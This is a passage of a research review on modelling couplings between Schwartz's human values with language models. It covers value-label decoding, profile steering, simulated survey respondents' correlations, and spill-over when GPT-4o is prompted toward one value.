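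### Detecting nineteen values in sentences

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested whether Schwartz's circle helps a model recognise values in text. They used English sentences that people had labelled for the nineteen narrower values, with 44,758 sentences for training and 14,569 for testing. About half of the sentences express at least one value.

Their baseline is DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model that reads a sentence and gives each value its own probability. It assigns a value if the probability reaches a threshold, which Yeste and Rosso chose separately for each value. They then added the circle in two ways, first during training and then when choosing the final labels. Both use the same distance between values i and j, numbered from 0 to 18 around the circle:

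D(i, j) = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|)

Neighbours are 0.11 apart, and the most distant values are 0.95 apart.

The training method adds a penalty to the usual measure of error. For a sentence with one correct value i, the penalty is:

λ × (D(i, 1)p₁ + D(i, 2)p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gives to the values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A probability of 0.3 on an immediate neighbour of the correct value adds 0.03λ, while the same probability on one of the most distant values adds 0.28λ. If a sentence has several correct values, the penalty is the average over them.

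Yeste and Rosso repeated the training with the values in a random order to check whether the order of the circle matters. As another control, they based the distances on how often values occur together in the training sentences. They trained every version five times, each with a different random seed.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Probability far from the correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 0.2934 | 0.1342 |
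| Penalty, Schwartz's circle | 0.2958 | 0.1305 |
| Penalty, random circle | 0.2949 | 0.1273 |
| Penalty, co-occurrence | 0.2945 | 0.1269 |
| Softened targets, Schwartz's circle | 0.1651 | 0.6988 |

F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds, and macro-F1 averages it over the nineteen values. The true circle raised macro-F1 by 0.0024, which is within the variation between seeds (p = 0.19). The random circle did almost as well, and it reduced the probability given to values far from the correct ones slightly more. This is probably because every wrong value lies at some distance from the correct one in any ordering, so every version of the penalty trains the model to give wrong values less probability.

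The last row of the table shows a second method, which trains the model to give some probability to values near the correct one. The targets it sets for those nearby values are far too high. The target for a value at distance D is exp(−D²/τ), and the smallest τ that Yeste and Rosso tried was 0.1. Even at that setting, an immediate neighbour gets a target of 0.90, and the targets for a sentence with one correct value add up to 5.3. This probably explains why performance collapsed, so the result is weak evidence about whether a milder version could help.

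### Choosing the labels together

The second use of the circle leaves the trained model alone and changes how it picks labels. For each sentence, a decoder looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = sum of uₖ for the chosen values + sum of Wᵢⱼ for the chosen pairs

The term uₖ is the log-odds of value k's probability minus the log-odds of its threshold, so it is positive when the baseline would assign the label. W is at most 0.1 for values up to two steps apart, −0.2 for values at least eight steps apart, and zero for all other pairs. If every W were zero, the decoder would give the same labels as the baseline.

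These terms make only a small difference. If a value has a threshold of 0.30, the threshold effectively rises to 0.34 when the decoder has already chosen an opposing value, and falls to about 0.28 when it has already chosen an immediate neighbour. The decoder changed the labels of only 2.45% of the test sentences, or about 357.

Yeste and Rosso measured coherence with a "geometry cost", where lower is better. It is the sum of the share of wrong labels that lie opposite every correct value, the share that lie near a correct value, and the correlation between how far apart two values are and how often the model confuses them. They chose the decoder's settings on separate validation data, taking the settings with the lowest cost among those that kept at least 99% of the baseline's macro-F1.

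| Method | Macro-F1 | Wrong labels opposite the correct ones | Geometry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thresholds | 0.2934 | 0.5092 | 0.5634 |
| Decoder, Schwartz's circle | 0.2943 | 0.5072 | 0.5480 |
| Decoder, random circle | 0.2935 | 0.5099 | 0.5625 |
| Decoder, co-occurrence | 0.2935 | 0.5100 | 0.5628 |

Only the true circle lowered the cost noticeably. The difference from the random circle was 0.0145 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.023) and was significant for all five seeds. The comparison is well controlled because the decoders differ only in their distances.

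But this measure is defined by Schwartz's circle, so a decoder that pushes labels towards that circle has an advantage over one that pushes them towards a random circle, even if its labels are no more accurate. The improvement also comes entirely from the correlation between distance and confusion, which improved by 0.017, from −0.137 to −0.154. The share of wrong labels opposite the correct ones fell by 0.002 and the share near them rose by 0.004, so together these two components became slightly worse.

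Macro-F1, which does not depend on the circle, rose by 0.0009, a change that was not significant. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that the lack of a large fall is not due to the decoder, because the selection rule prevents one. The rule did allow macro-F1 to rise, however. On this evidence, using the circle makes labels fit the theory more closely but does not make them measurably more accurate.

The data also leave little room for a gain, because most sentences contain no pair of values for the decoder to get right. Training sentences with at least one value express 1.13 values on average, and only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences express more than one. F1 also scores each value separately, so joint prediction can add little once the separate probabilities are accurate. Long texts or whole conversations, in which several values appear together, would be a stronger test.

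The co-occurrence control is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Its distance is one minus the Jaccard index, which is the number of sentences with both values divided by the number with at least one. If two values each appear in 5% of sentences and together in 0.5%, their distance is 0.95. The decoder treats distances above 0.75 as opposition. If the same cut-off applied here, the decoder would have treated nearly every pair as opposed, including pairs that occur together more often than chance. The control's failure is therefore weak evidence that couplings learned from data don't help.

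Yeste and Rosso also described the circle in a prompt to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger language model that they did not train for the task. Here too, the labels moved closer to the theory without becoming more accurate. Compared with a prompt that only defined the values, the geometry cost fell from 0.5757 to 0.5633, but macro-F1 also fell, from 0.2430 to 0.2396. The model also gave more labels per sentence, 1.50 instead of 1.07.

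### Language models steered towards a whole profile

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, criticise existing methods for treating values as independent and equally important. Their own method, COUPLE, gives a language model a target profile, such as 5 for security and 4 for universalism, and asks it to answer a question in a way that reflects these priorities. It works in three steps:

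1. A language model scores how strongly a first answer expresses each value, from 1 to 5, and lists the phrases that express it.
2. If the scores are too far from the target, the method replaces them with the target scores.
3. The model writes a new key phrase for each value and then combines the phrases into a new answer.

Couplings enter in the third step. The formulas contain a graph that marks pairs of values as compatible, opposed or unrelated, and a "covariance matrix" that represents their relative importance. But Guo and colleagues don't estimate any covariances from data. The matrix records facts such as a score of 5 for self-direction and 3 for conformity. They prompt the model to weaken the phrase for a value if an opposing value has a high score, and to reflect both values if they are related.

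They tested the method on 396 questions about public issues, with target profiles for ten countries and five groups of people. Another language model scored the values in each answer. The table gives the error (lower is better) and the rank correlation between the target scores and the answer's scores (higher is better).

| Method | Error, GPT-4.1-mini | Correlation, GPT-4.1-mini | Error, DeepSeek-R1 | Correlation, DeepSeek-R1 |
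|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile in the prompt | 2.182 | 0.620 | 1.720 | 0.708 |
| Tree of Thought | 1.975 | 0.752 | 1.753 | 0.698 |
| COUPLE | 1.433 | 0.778 | 1.082 | 0.798 |
| COUPLE without the causal model | 1.873 | 0.752 | 1.836 | 0.657 |
| COUPLE without key phrases | 1.812 | 0.761 | 1.790 | 0.681 |
| COUPLE without revising the first answer | 1.546 | 0.779 | 1.416 | 0.705 |

COUPLE had the lowest error with both models. Human judges preferred its answers in 64% of comparisons with the simple prompt and preferred the simple prompt's answers in 10%, with the rest tied. But none of the ablations removes only the links between values. Removing the causal model also removes the analysis of which values produced the first answer. Without the causal model, DeepSeek-R1 had a higher error than with the simple prompt, so the remaining steps may need that analysis to work. A direct test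 would delete only the prompt's instructions about related and opposing values.

Extra reasoning may explain part of the gain. Tree of Thought, which writes several candidate answers and refines the best one, also beat the simple prompt on GPT-4.1-mini, though not on DeepSeek-R1. COUPLE has another advantage because it scores and revises its answers with a version of the evaluation's rubric. On two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, COUPLE's error was slightly higher than the simple prompt's. The small models did better after Guo and colleagues trained them on answers that a stronger model wrote using COUPLE.

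The size of the errors is also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues define the error as the average gap between target and actual scores, which can't exceed 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet for one group of people, GPT-4.1-mini without any instructions has an error of 5.491. The figures may be totals over several values. If so, the error would tend to grow with the number of values in the profile, which would weaken their finding that the baseline gets worse as profiles get longer while COUPLE stays more stable.

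More basically, this experiment provides little evidence about correlations between people's values because the target profile already gives a score for every value in the test, so the model never has to infer one value from another. Instead, it has to write one answer that expresses several values to the right degree. Couplings would matter for inference if the profile gave scores for only three values and the test measured the other seven.

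### Transfer from trained questions to new ones

If training a model to predict answers about some values improves its predictions about others, couplings could be the reason. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training models to predict a person's answer to one question from eleven background features, including country, age, income, religion and education. The models weren't given the person's other answers, so they couldn't use any dependence between answers among people with the same background.

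The choice of data reduces the couplings further. Zhu and colleagues selected 16 questions for training partly because the questions were independent of one another and overlapped little. They also dropped a question for any background profile whose members disagreed about it. This filter affects only profiles that several people share, which make up about a third of the data, because a profile with one member can't contain disagreement.

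After training, models of four sizes became more accurate on questions about seven new categories of values. The gains were largest for the smallest models and shrank above four billion parameters. For the two larger models, though, the overall spread of predicted answers moved slightly further from the real one.

The improvement was larger for questions closer in meaning to the training questions. Its correlation with average distance in meaning from the training questions was −0.45, and its correlation with distance to the nearest one was −0.20. Zhu and colleagues infer that the models learned general links between background and values instead of memorising answers. This is plausible, and such links would be a limited kind of coupling, since answers about religion and family may both follow from a person's age. But small models may also have improved because they learned how to handle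 survey questions and answer in the required form. Training the same models on shuffled answers would separate the two explanations.

Zhu and colleagues did test other parts of their method separately. A model with four billion parameters had 44.3% accuracy on new background profiles before training, 47.9% after training with the filter, and 46.5% after training without it. Training without their fixed reasoning steps gave 46.2%. These differences are due to the data and the training method, not to couplings.

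### From questionnaires to situations

Even a perfect model of how questionnaire scores are coupled might be little help in predicting which values people put first in a particular situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in a Schwartz questionnaire. They then had the same people rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations and write a response to each situation.

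The researchers took pairs of values that a person had ranked in a situation and checked whether the person's questionnaire put them in the same order. It did so about 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. Other people's questionnaires matched the person's rankings less often the more their profiles differed from the person's own, so the questionnaire contains some information. The low figure may be partly due to noise, because the questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values and a language model translated the values people named into Schwartz's categories.

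Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity had a larger average share than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but a much smaller one in questions about personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361). A single covariance matrix for people's general priorities can't represent this reversal. A model would need weights that depend on the situation.

Yao and colleagues found that the order of the values carries information about the responses. A language model judged that 95.3% of responses fitted the values the person had selected. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the response unchanged, this share fell to 84.5%, and the share of responses that clearly reflected the exact order fell from 34.9% to 12.5%.

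They define cultural alignment as matching the distribution of judgements in a community, and they keep each participant's answers linked. A modeller can therefore try to match either the marginal distributions of people's priorities or their joint distribution. Only the joint target would penalise a model that treats the values as independent.

The study also helps explain why personal weights predicted so little in PRISM, the set of rated conversations used to test low-rank reward models. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one response in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. If people mostly choose responses for other reasons, their choices are a poor test of any model of their values, with or without couplings.

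### Sorting the comparisons

The table sorts the main comparisons by what differed between the two methods.

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit with and without covariances | Only the correlations between weights | Fit can't get worse, estimated trade-offs can change a lot, and the cause of the correlations stays unclear |
| Yeste and Rosso: true or random circle in the decoder | Only the order of the values | More coherent labels by a measure based on the circle, no clear gain in accuracy |
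| Jiang and colleagues: similar respondents or everybody | 200 answers from the person, and so the couplings among them | 8.8 points more accurate |
| Jiang and colleagues: trained model or similar respondents | Capacity and training data | 1.0 point more accurate |
| Guo and colleagues: COUPLE or a simple prompt | Links between values, several reasoning steps and a scoring rubric | Closer to the target profile with large models |
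| Zhu and colleagues: before or after training | Training on background and survey answers | More accurate on new questions |

The survey result is the best evidence that couplings improve predictions about people, but it doesn't separate couplings between value dimensions from couplings among questions about the same dimension. A researcher could separate them with the same data by sorting the questions into value dimensions and training two models to predict each answer. Both models would use the person's country and background. One would also use the person's other answers on the same dimension, and the other would also use all their other answers.

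The data set should be large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point in accuracy. With 800 people and 117 predictions for each, the standard error of an accuracy near 74% would be about 0.14 points if all predictions were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because some people are easier to predict than others. The researcher could also vary the number of known answers per dimension to check whether the benefit of couplings shrinks as quickly as theory predicts.

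## Do language models reproduce the correlations found in people?

Researchers also use language models to simulate survey respondents, for instance by telling a model to answer as a conservative or as a 40-year-old nurse. Most simulated respondents have no real counterpart to check their answers against, so researchers compare whole samples. They check whether the model's answers to each question have the same spread as people's answers, and some now also check whether answers to the same questions are correlated in both samples.

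### Comparing two tables of correlations

The researcher makes two tables of the correlations between every pair of questions, one from the human data and one from the model's answers. Each pair appears twice in a table, and every question correlates at 1 with itself, so the researcher keeps only the entries on one side of the diagonal. With k questions, that leaves two lists of k(k − 1)/2 correlations.

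The researcher can compare the lists in two ways. Correlating them shows whether the same pairs have high and low correlations (the pattern agreement). Squaring the difference for each pair, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives the typical size of the gap. Here are both measures for three values and four imaginary models:

| | Tradition and conformity | Tradition and stimulation | Conformity and stimulation | Pattern agreement | Gap |
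|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 | | |
| Half as strong | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| All raised by 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| No correlations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Undefined | 0.36 |
| Two pairs swapped | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.68 | 0.65 |

Neither pattern agreement nor the gap is enough on its own. The second model has perfect pattern agreement, even though it turns a negative correlation between conformity and stimulation into a weakly positive one. A tendency to give high answers to every question has a similar effect. The third model treats the values as independent, yet its gap is hardly larger than the second model's.

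### Better averages, worse correlations

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, answer like members of a group. The first was a persona prompt, which tells the model whose perspective to take. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, using OpinionGPT, an existing version of Phi-3 with a separate add-on for each group. Each add-on was trained on text from Reddit forums where that group answers questions.

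They chose ten groups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. For each group, they drew 500 answers to each of 193 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. For eight of the ten groups, fine-tuning improved the marginal distributions more than persona prompts did.

They averaged each group's answers to each question and correlated these averages across the ten groups. They could not correlate answers across respondents because they drew every answer separately, so no simulated respondent answered two questions. They left out 18 questions whose answers have no natural order, leaving 175 questions and 15,225 pairs of questions. They repeated the analysis with the questions combined into 12 topics.

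| | Pattern agreement, questions | Gap, questions | Pattern agreement, topics | Gap, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Fine-tuning gave better marginals than persona prompting but lower pattern agreement. Williams and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning's separate add-ons diverge, whereas persona prompts use one shared model for all ten groups. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

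Both methods have a smaller gap than the shuffled data, but this is weak evidence that they reproduce the pattern. Shuffling ten averages still produces chance correlations, typically about a third in size. A table of zeros would have no chance correlations and a gap of about 0.78. A pattern agreement of 0.158 accounts for only 2.5% of the variation in the human correlations, so most of the improvement beyond the table of zeros probably comes from having a similar average level of correlation to the human data.

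The comparison uses only ten data points per question. Men and women have similar averages on most questions, so the human correlations may mainly describe how the four regional groups differ. They are closer to country-level correlations than to correlations among individuals. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.15 to 0.17 for persona prompts), but they account only for randomness in the model's answers. Using ten other groups could change which method does better, though the results would have to change a great deal for either method to come close to 0.999.

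Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found the same reversal with simulated individuals. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each conversation covered all the questions and counted as one respondent, so he could correlate answers across conversations much as survey researchers do across people.

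Mistral, when it had to justify each answer before giving it, came closest to the American averages, about as close as some other Western countries. But its correlations differed more from the American ones than those of any two countries in the study differed from each other. Across all models, prompts and countries, setups with more accurate averages tended to have less accurate correlations (r = −0.39).

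### Correlations that are too strong

Libovický measures this difference with the self-correlation distance. He subtracts one table of correlations from the other, squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root. The measure is therefore a version of the gap, not of the pattern agreement. The published values are evidently rescaled, because the diagonal alone would give a single table with 143 questions a size of about 12. Only comparisons between the published values are therefore informative.

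The distances between models and people ranged from 1.1 to 2.1. Between countries they ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Libovický concludes that all the models impose more rigid correlations than people have. The same calculation for a single table measures how strong its correlations are overall, and gives about 1.66 for people. The models' figures, in comparison with American respondents, are less uniform than his conclusion suggests:

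| Model | Strength, answer only | Distance, answer only | Strength, justification first | Distance, justification first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | 1.77 | 1.17 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | 2.55 | 1.56 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.33 | 2.13 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

Four of the eight setups have much stronger correlations than people, two are close to the human level and two are below it. For the four stronger setups, strength alone accounts for much of the distance. A table with a strength of 2.80 must be at least 1.14 away from one with a strength of 1.66, even if their patterns are identical. LLaMA 3 with justifications has nearly the human strength but is still 1.29 away, so its correlations must be between the wrong questions or in the wrong direction.

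The strong correlations may come from the conversation itself. Libovický gave the models no personas, so the respondents differed only through random variation in the output. Once a model gives a patriotic answer, that answer stays in the conversation and makes further patriotic answers more likely. All the models were too consistent on questions about cultural identity and national pride.

### Where the differences between respondents come from

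A correlation can only arise if respondents differ, so the results depend heavily on how researchers vary the simulated respondents. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire for the nineteen values. Six models from 2023 and 2024 each filled in the whole questionnaire 300 times for every combination of five prompts and two temperatures (temperature sets how random the output is).

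The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others added, respectively, a name, demographic details with a job and a hobby, and a short description of a person that the model had written itself. The fifth, called "Value Anchoring", told the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Each of the nineteen values had its own anchor.

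Rozen and colleagues then mapped the correlations by multidimensional scaling, the method used in most tests of Schwartz's circle. They shifted and rotated each model's map to fit a map based on the people Schwartz and Cieciuch surveyed, then added up the squared distances between matching points.

| Prompt | Distance from the human map, across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 to 0.92 |
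| Demographic details | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Description written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value Anchoring | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The basic prompt failed partly because it produced nearly identical respondents. With one model at the lowest temperature, some values did not vary at all, so their correlations could not be calculated. Value Anchoring came closest to the human map for almost every model and temperature. It tied with the model-written descriptions in one case, and demographic details came slightly closer for the larger version of Gemma 2 at the higher temperature (0.15 against 0.17).

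Rozen and colleagues also explain why anchoring works. A model gives the anchored value its highest score, and the scores of the other values fall smoothly with their distance from it around the circle. Because the prompt mentioned only one of the nineteen values, this pattern shows that the models have learned which values go together.

But the method also produces a circle almost by construction. Let α be a value's angle on the circle and φ the angle of the anchor, and suppose that the score is cos(α − φ). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values at angles α and β is:

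r = cos(α − β)

Values at opposite points then correlate at −1, whereas in people even openness and conservation correlate at only −0.73 on average. Random variation in the answers would weaken the simulated correlations, but nothing ensures that they would match the human level. The maps could hardly show this difference, because they mainly represent the relative size of the correlations. Anchoring also produces a sample with equal numbers of nineteen types of people, unlike any real population.

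Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, instead kept the prompt the same. They had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority. In this procedure, called a Q-sort, each column has a fixed number of places, so people have to trade the statements off against one another. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers converted each ranking into the same columns.

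A factor analysis of the human sorts found three viewpoints, which the researchers call Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. They mapped the statements using each statement's scores under the three viewpoints. For each model, they made another map from the three main ways its ten rankings differed. After they rotated the maps to match, the highest agreement between a model's map and the human map was 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rank correlation between the distances separating statements on the two maps never exceeded 0.18. Five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature gave no result because the repeated rankings were too similar.

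These low scores are weak evidence that the models lack the human structure. The human map reflects disagreements among people, while the models' maps reflect random differences between repeated answers to one prompt, so there is little reason to expect them to match. The rankings also depended on the prompt's wording. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other. A fairer test would give the models the backgrounds of the 35 people.

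### What the wording of the questions reveals

A language model can also produce a table of correlations without simulating respondents. It represents a text as an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, calculated an embedding for each of the same 57 items and correlated the embeddings, treating each position in the list as a respondent.

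Raw embeddings rarely correlate negatively, because the items share much of their wording ("It is important to him/her ..."). The researchers therefore subtract the average embedding of all the items from each item's embedding, a method they call SQuID. If each position in the embedding is treated as a respondent, this is the same centring that survey researchers apply to people's answers. It forces the average correlation among nineteen values of equal variance to be −1/18, or about −0.06. This effect is small, so most of the differences between pairs come from the text.

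Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations from the embeddings had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ones (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.80). The wording of the items therefore explains 55% of the variation in how strongly people's values correlate. This result comes from the best of five embedding models, and the whole calculation took less than 20 minutes on a 2018 laptop.

The agreement may arise because models learned from text which values people hold together, or simply because people give similar answers to items with similar meanings. If the second is true, some of the correlation in the human data comes from similarities between the questionnaire's items rather than from people's values. The questionnaire and Schwartz's theory may also have been in the models' training data. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the models no information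 about the aim.

Here too, the model's structure is somewhat tidier than the human one. The items for each value had an average internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the maximum) of 0.77 in the embeddings and 0.70 in people. A single set of embeddings gives only one table of correlations, so it can't show how they differ between populations, as they do in the surveys that Rudnev and colleagues combined. But a modeller with few respondents could use such a table as a starting point, instead of a prior that favours correlations near zero.

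### Answering together or one question at a time

The best agreement between simulated respondents and people in the pattern of correlations is in *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which also covers recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their performance and engagement at work and their attitudes to change, but not about their values. For each of 100 of these employees, 47 models were given eleven facts, such as age, education and position, and each model answered all 68 questions in a single reply.

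Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a Gaussian copula to the answers of the other 163 employees. This model keeps the distribution of answers to each question and adds correlations between answers to different questions. The table shows how well the correlations from each source matched those in the answers of all 263 employees.

| Source of the answers | Pattern agreement |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.92 |
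| MiniMax M2.7, the best language model | 0.807 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.805 |
| Median of the 47 language models | 0.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.45 |
| Each question drawn independently | 0.00 |

The real employees and the copula have an advantage here because the 263 people in the reference include those 100 employees and the 163 people to whom the researchers fitted the copula. When the researchers used only the 100 employees as the reference, the best language models scored 0.78, the copula averaged 0.77 and a second sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.73. So with samples this small, the best models match the human correlation pattern as closely as other real people do. The top score is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of 47, and a model can score well on pattern agreement even if all its correlations are too high.

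A researcher who already has answers from 163 people gains nothing on this measure by replacing the copula with a language model. A researcher without any such answers cannot use the copula, but can use the language model, which reproduces much of the pattern from its general training.

This result is far better than the 0.158 that Williams and colleagues found, for several possible reasons. The models here are mostly larger and newer, they wrote all their answers in one reply, and the correlations are across individuals rather than ten group averages. The questions also differ. The 68 items belong to 12 narrow scales, each with several similar items, so a model can score well by recognising which items belong together. The embeddings showed how well wording alone can predict the correlations. The 175 questions from the World Values Survey cover a wider range of topics, so similar wording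 helps less.

Newer models were not more human-like. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines on an overall score that combines the correlations with four other measures. In five lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score higher by that much in any line.

The researchers also tested fourteen "decision models", which come close to an independent-factor model. These models return a probability for every answer to every question and write no text. When the researchers split the questions into three separate requests, 98% of one model's rounded answers stayed the same, so its answer to one question hardly depends on the other questions. If a researcher draws each answer separately from such probabilities, the answers to two questions can correlate only because both depend on the person's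 profile.

The profile explains little of the correlation among answers. A regression that predicted each answer from the profile reached a pattern agreement of at most 0.23. The best decision model reached 0.66, and 33 of the 47 text-writing models scored higher. When the researchers drew answers at random from the decision models' probabilities, agreement fell for all fourteen decision models, and by more than half for seven.

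GPT-6 Luna is available in both forms. It scored 0.57 when it wrote its answers and 0.34 as a decision model, a difference of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). The prompts also differed, and the two services may not run exactly the same model, so the difference may not be due to the form alone. But it is consistent with the fact that a model writing 68 answers in a row can base later answers on earlier ones as well as on the profile.

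### People who depart from their group's pattern

In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the value-action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) tested personas with unusual combinations of values. He described twelve personas by their positions on ten topics behind Inglehart and Welzel's map, such as religion, trust and political participation. Four were moderate, four were at the extremes of the map, and four were "incongruous", with beliefs from opposite ends of an axis, such as believing in God and also supporting abortion, euthanasia and homosexuality.

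In a series of moral dilemmas, each model stated how much it agreed with a value and, separately, chose an action. Lakerveld measured the distance between the stated agreement and the chosen action on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

| Model | No persona | Moderate | Extreme | Incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.673 | 0.493 | 0.657 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.642 | 0.424 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
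| Gemma 4 31B | 0.650 | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.572 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.564 | 0.438 | 0.546 | 0.647 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.642 | 0.379 | 0.491 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.629 | 0.400 | 0.531 | 0.590 |

For every model, incongruous personas were further from consistency than moderate or extreme ones. With GPT-OSS 20B, they did worse than no persona. Moderate personas have an advantage on this measure because two answers near the middle of a scale can't be far apart. Extreme personas are a better comparison, and the incongruous ones were 0.03 to 0.10 further from consistency than they were.

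The test doesn't show whether a model represents such a person correctly, because it doesn't compare the model's answers with human ones. People with mixed values might also act less consistently with what they say. Lakerveld cites more direct evidence from a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that models represent incongruous personas less well and tend to turn them into a stereotype of their broader social group.

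Many people are above average on one of two correlated values and below average on the other. In Inglehart and Welzel's analysis of individuals, the importance of God and the rejection of abortion had loadings of 0.70 and 0.61 on the same factor. If that factor accounts for the link between them, they correlate at about 0.43. If both attitudes also follow a normal distribution, 36% of people are above average on one and below average on the other. In a simulated population where the correlation is 0.8, only 20% would be.

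Suppose a model has to predict someone's rejection of abortion from the importance they give to God, and both variables have a variance of 1. The table compares two people who are one standard deviation more religious than average. One is also one standard deviation above average in rejecting abortion, and the other is one standard deviation below.

| Correlation in the model | Squared error, usual combination | Squared error, unusual combination | Average over everybody |
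|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.43 (true) | 0.32 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 (too strong) | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Even the correct coupling doubles the error for the religious person who accepts abortion, compared with assuming independence, and an exaggerated coupling more than triples it. The exaggerated model's average error is still slightly lower than the independent model's, so a test that reports only the average would favour it, even though its errors are largest for people who depart from the pattern.

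A fitted statistical model keeps the answers people give and uses correlations only to predict the missing ones. Asking people with unusual combinations of views about both issues would therefore stop the model from assigning them the usual combination. A language model that turns an unusual persona into a stereotype does not reliably keep the persona's stated beliefs, even when the prompt includes both. Researchers who simulate respondents can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for people whose known answers go against the usual correlations.

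## What happens to other values when a language model is changed on one?

Simulated respondents differ because researchers give them different prompts, so the correlations among their answers partly reflect the choice of prompts. A more direct test of coupling is to change one value in a model and measure the rest. Researchers make this change, called steering, with a prompt, with further training or by altering the numbers that the model computes internally. If a model stored each value separately, steering it towards power would raise its power score and cause no spill-over, meaning no change in its other scores.

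### Steering GPT-4o one value at a time

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The test items are replies to questions people had put to chatbots, online forums or an advice column. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in a short Schwartz questionnaire. A reply counts towards a value if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with people's scores on that value. The model rates the same replies, and its score on a value is its average rating of that value's replies minus its average rating of all replies.

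The researchers steered the model toward each of the ten values by telling it that it held that value, such as power, and giving a one-line definition. They compared the resulting scores with those of the unsteered model.

| Steered towards | Change in that value | Largest rise elsewhere | Largest fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.48 | Security, +0.39 | Benevolence, −0.32 |
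| Stimulation | +0.33 | Hedonism, +0.67 | Universalism, −0.82 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | Stimulation, +0.24 | Benevolence, −0.89 |
| Achievement | +0.19 | Self-direction, +0.63 | Universalism, −0.67 |
| Power | +0.55 | Achievement, +0.49 | Universalism, −1.10 |
| Security | +0.56 | Self-direction, +0.84 | Stimulation, −0.67 |
| Conformity | +0.38 | Security, +0.45 | Hedonism, −0.33 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | Conformity, +0.75 | Benevolence, −0.75 |
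| Benevolence | +0.11 | Security, +1.08 | Stimulation, −0.36 |
| Universalism | +0.66 | Security, +0.59 | Power, −0.41 |

Prompting a language model towards one value also changes its other values substantially. In six of the ten cases, another value rose more than the one named in the prompt. On average, the changes followed Schwartz's circle. The named value rose by 0.47, its neighbours by 0.22 and values two steps away by 0.07. Values three steps away hardly moved, those four steps away fell by 0.23, and opposites fell by 0.18.

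Some individual results contradict the circle. Security and self-direction are opposites on it, yet steering towards either raised the other. Steering towards benevolence barely raised benevolence but raised security by 1.08. Han and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence.

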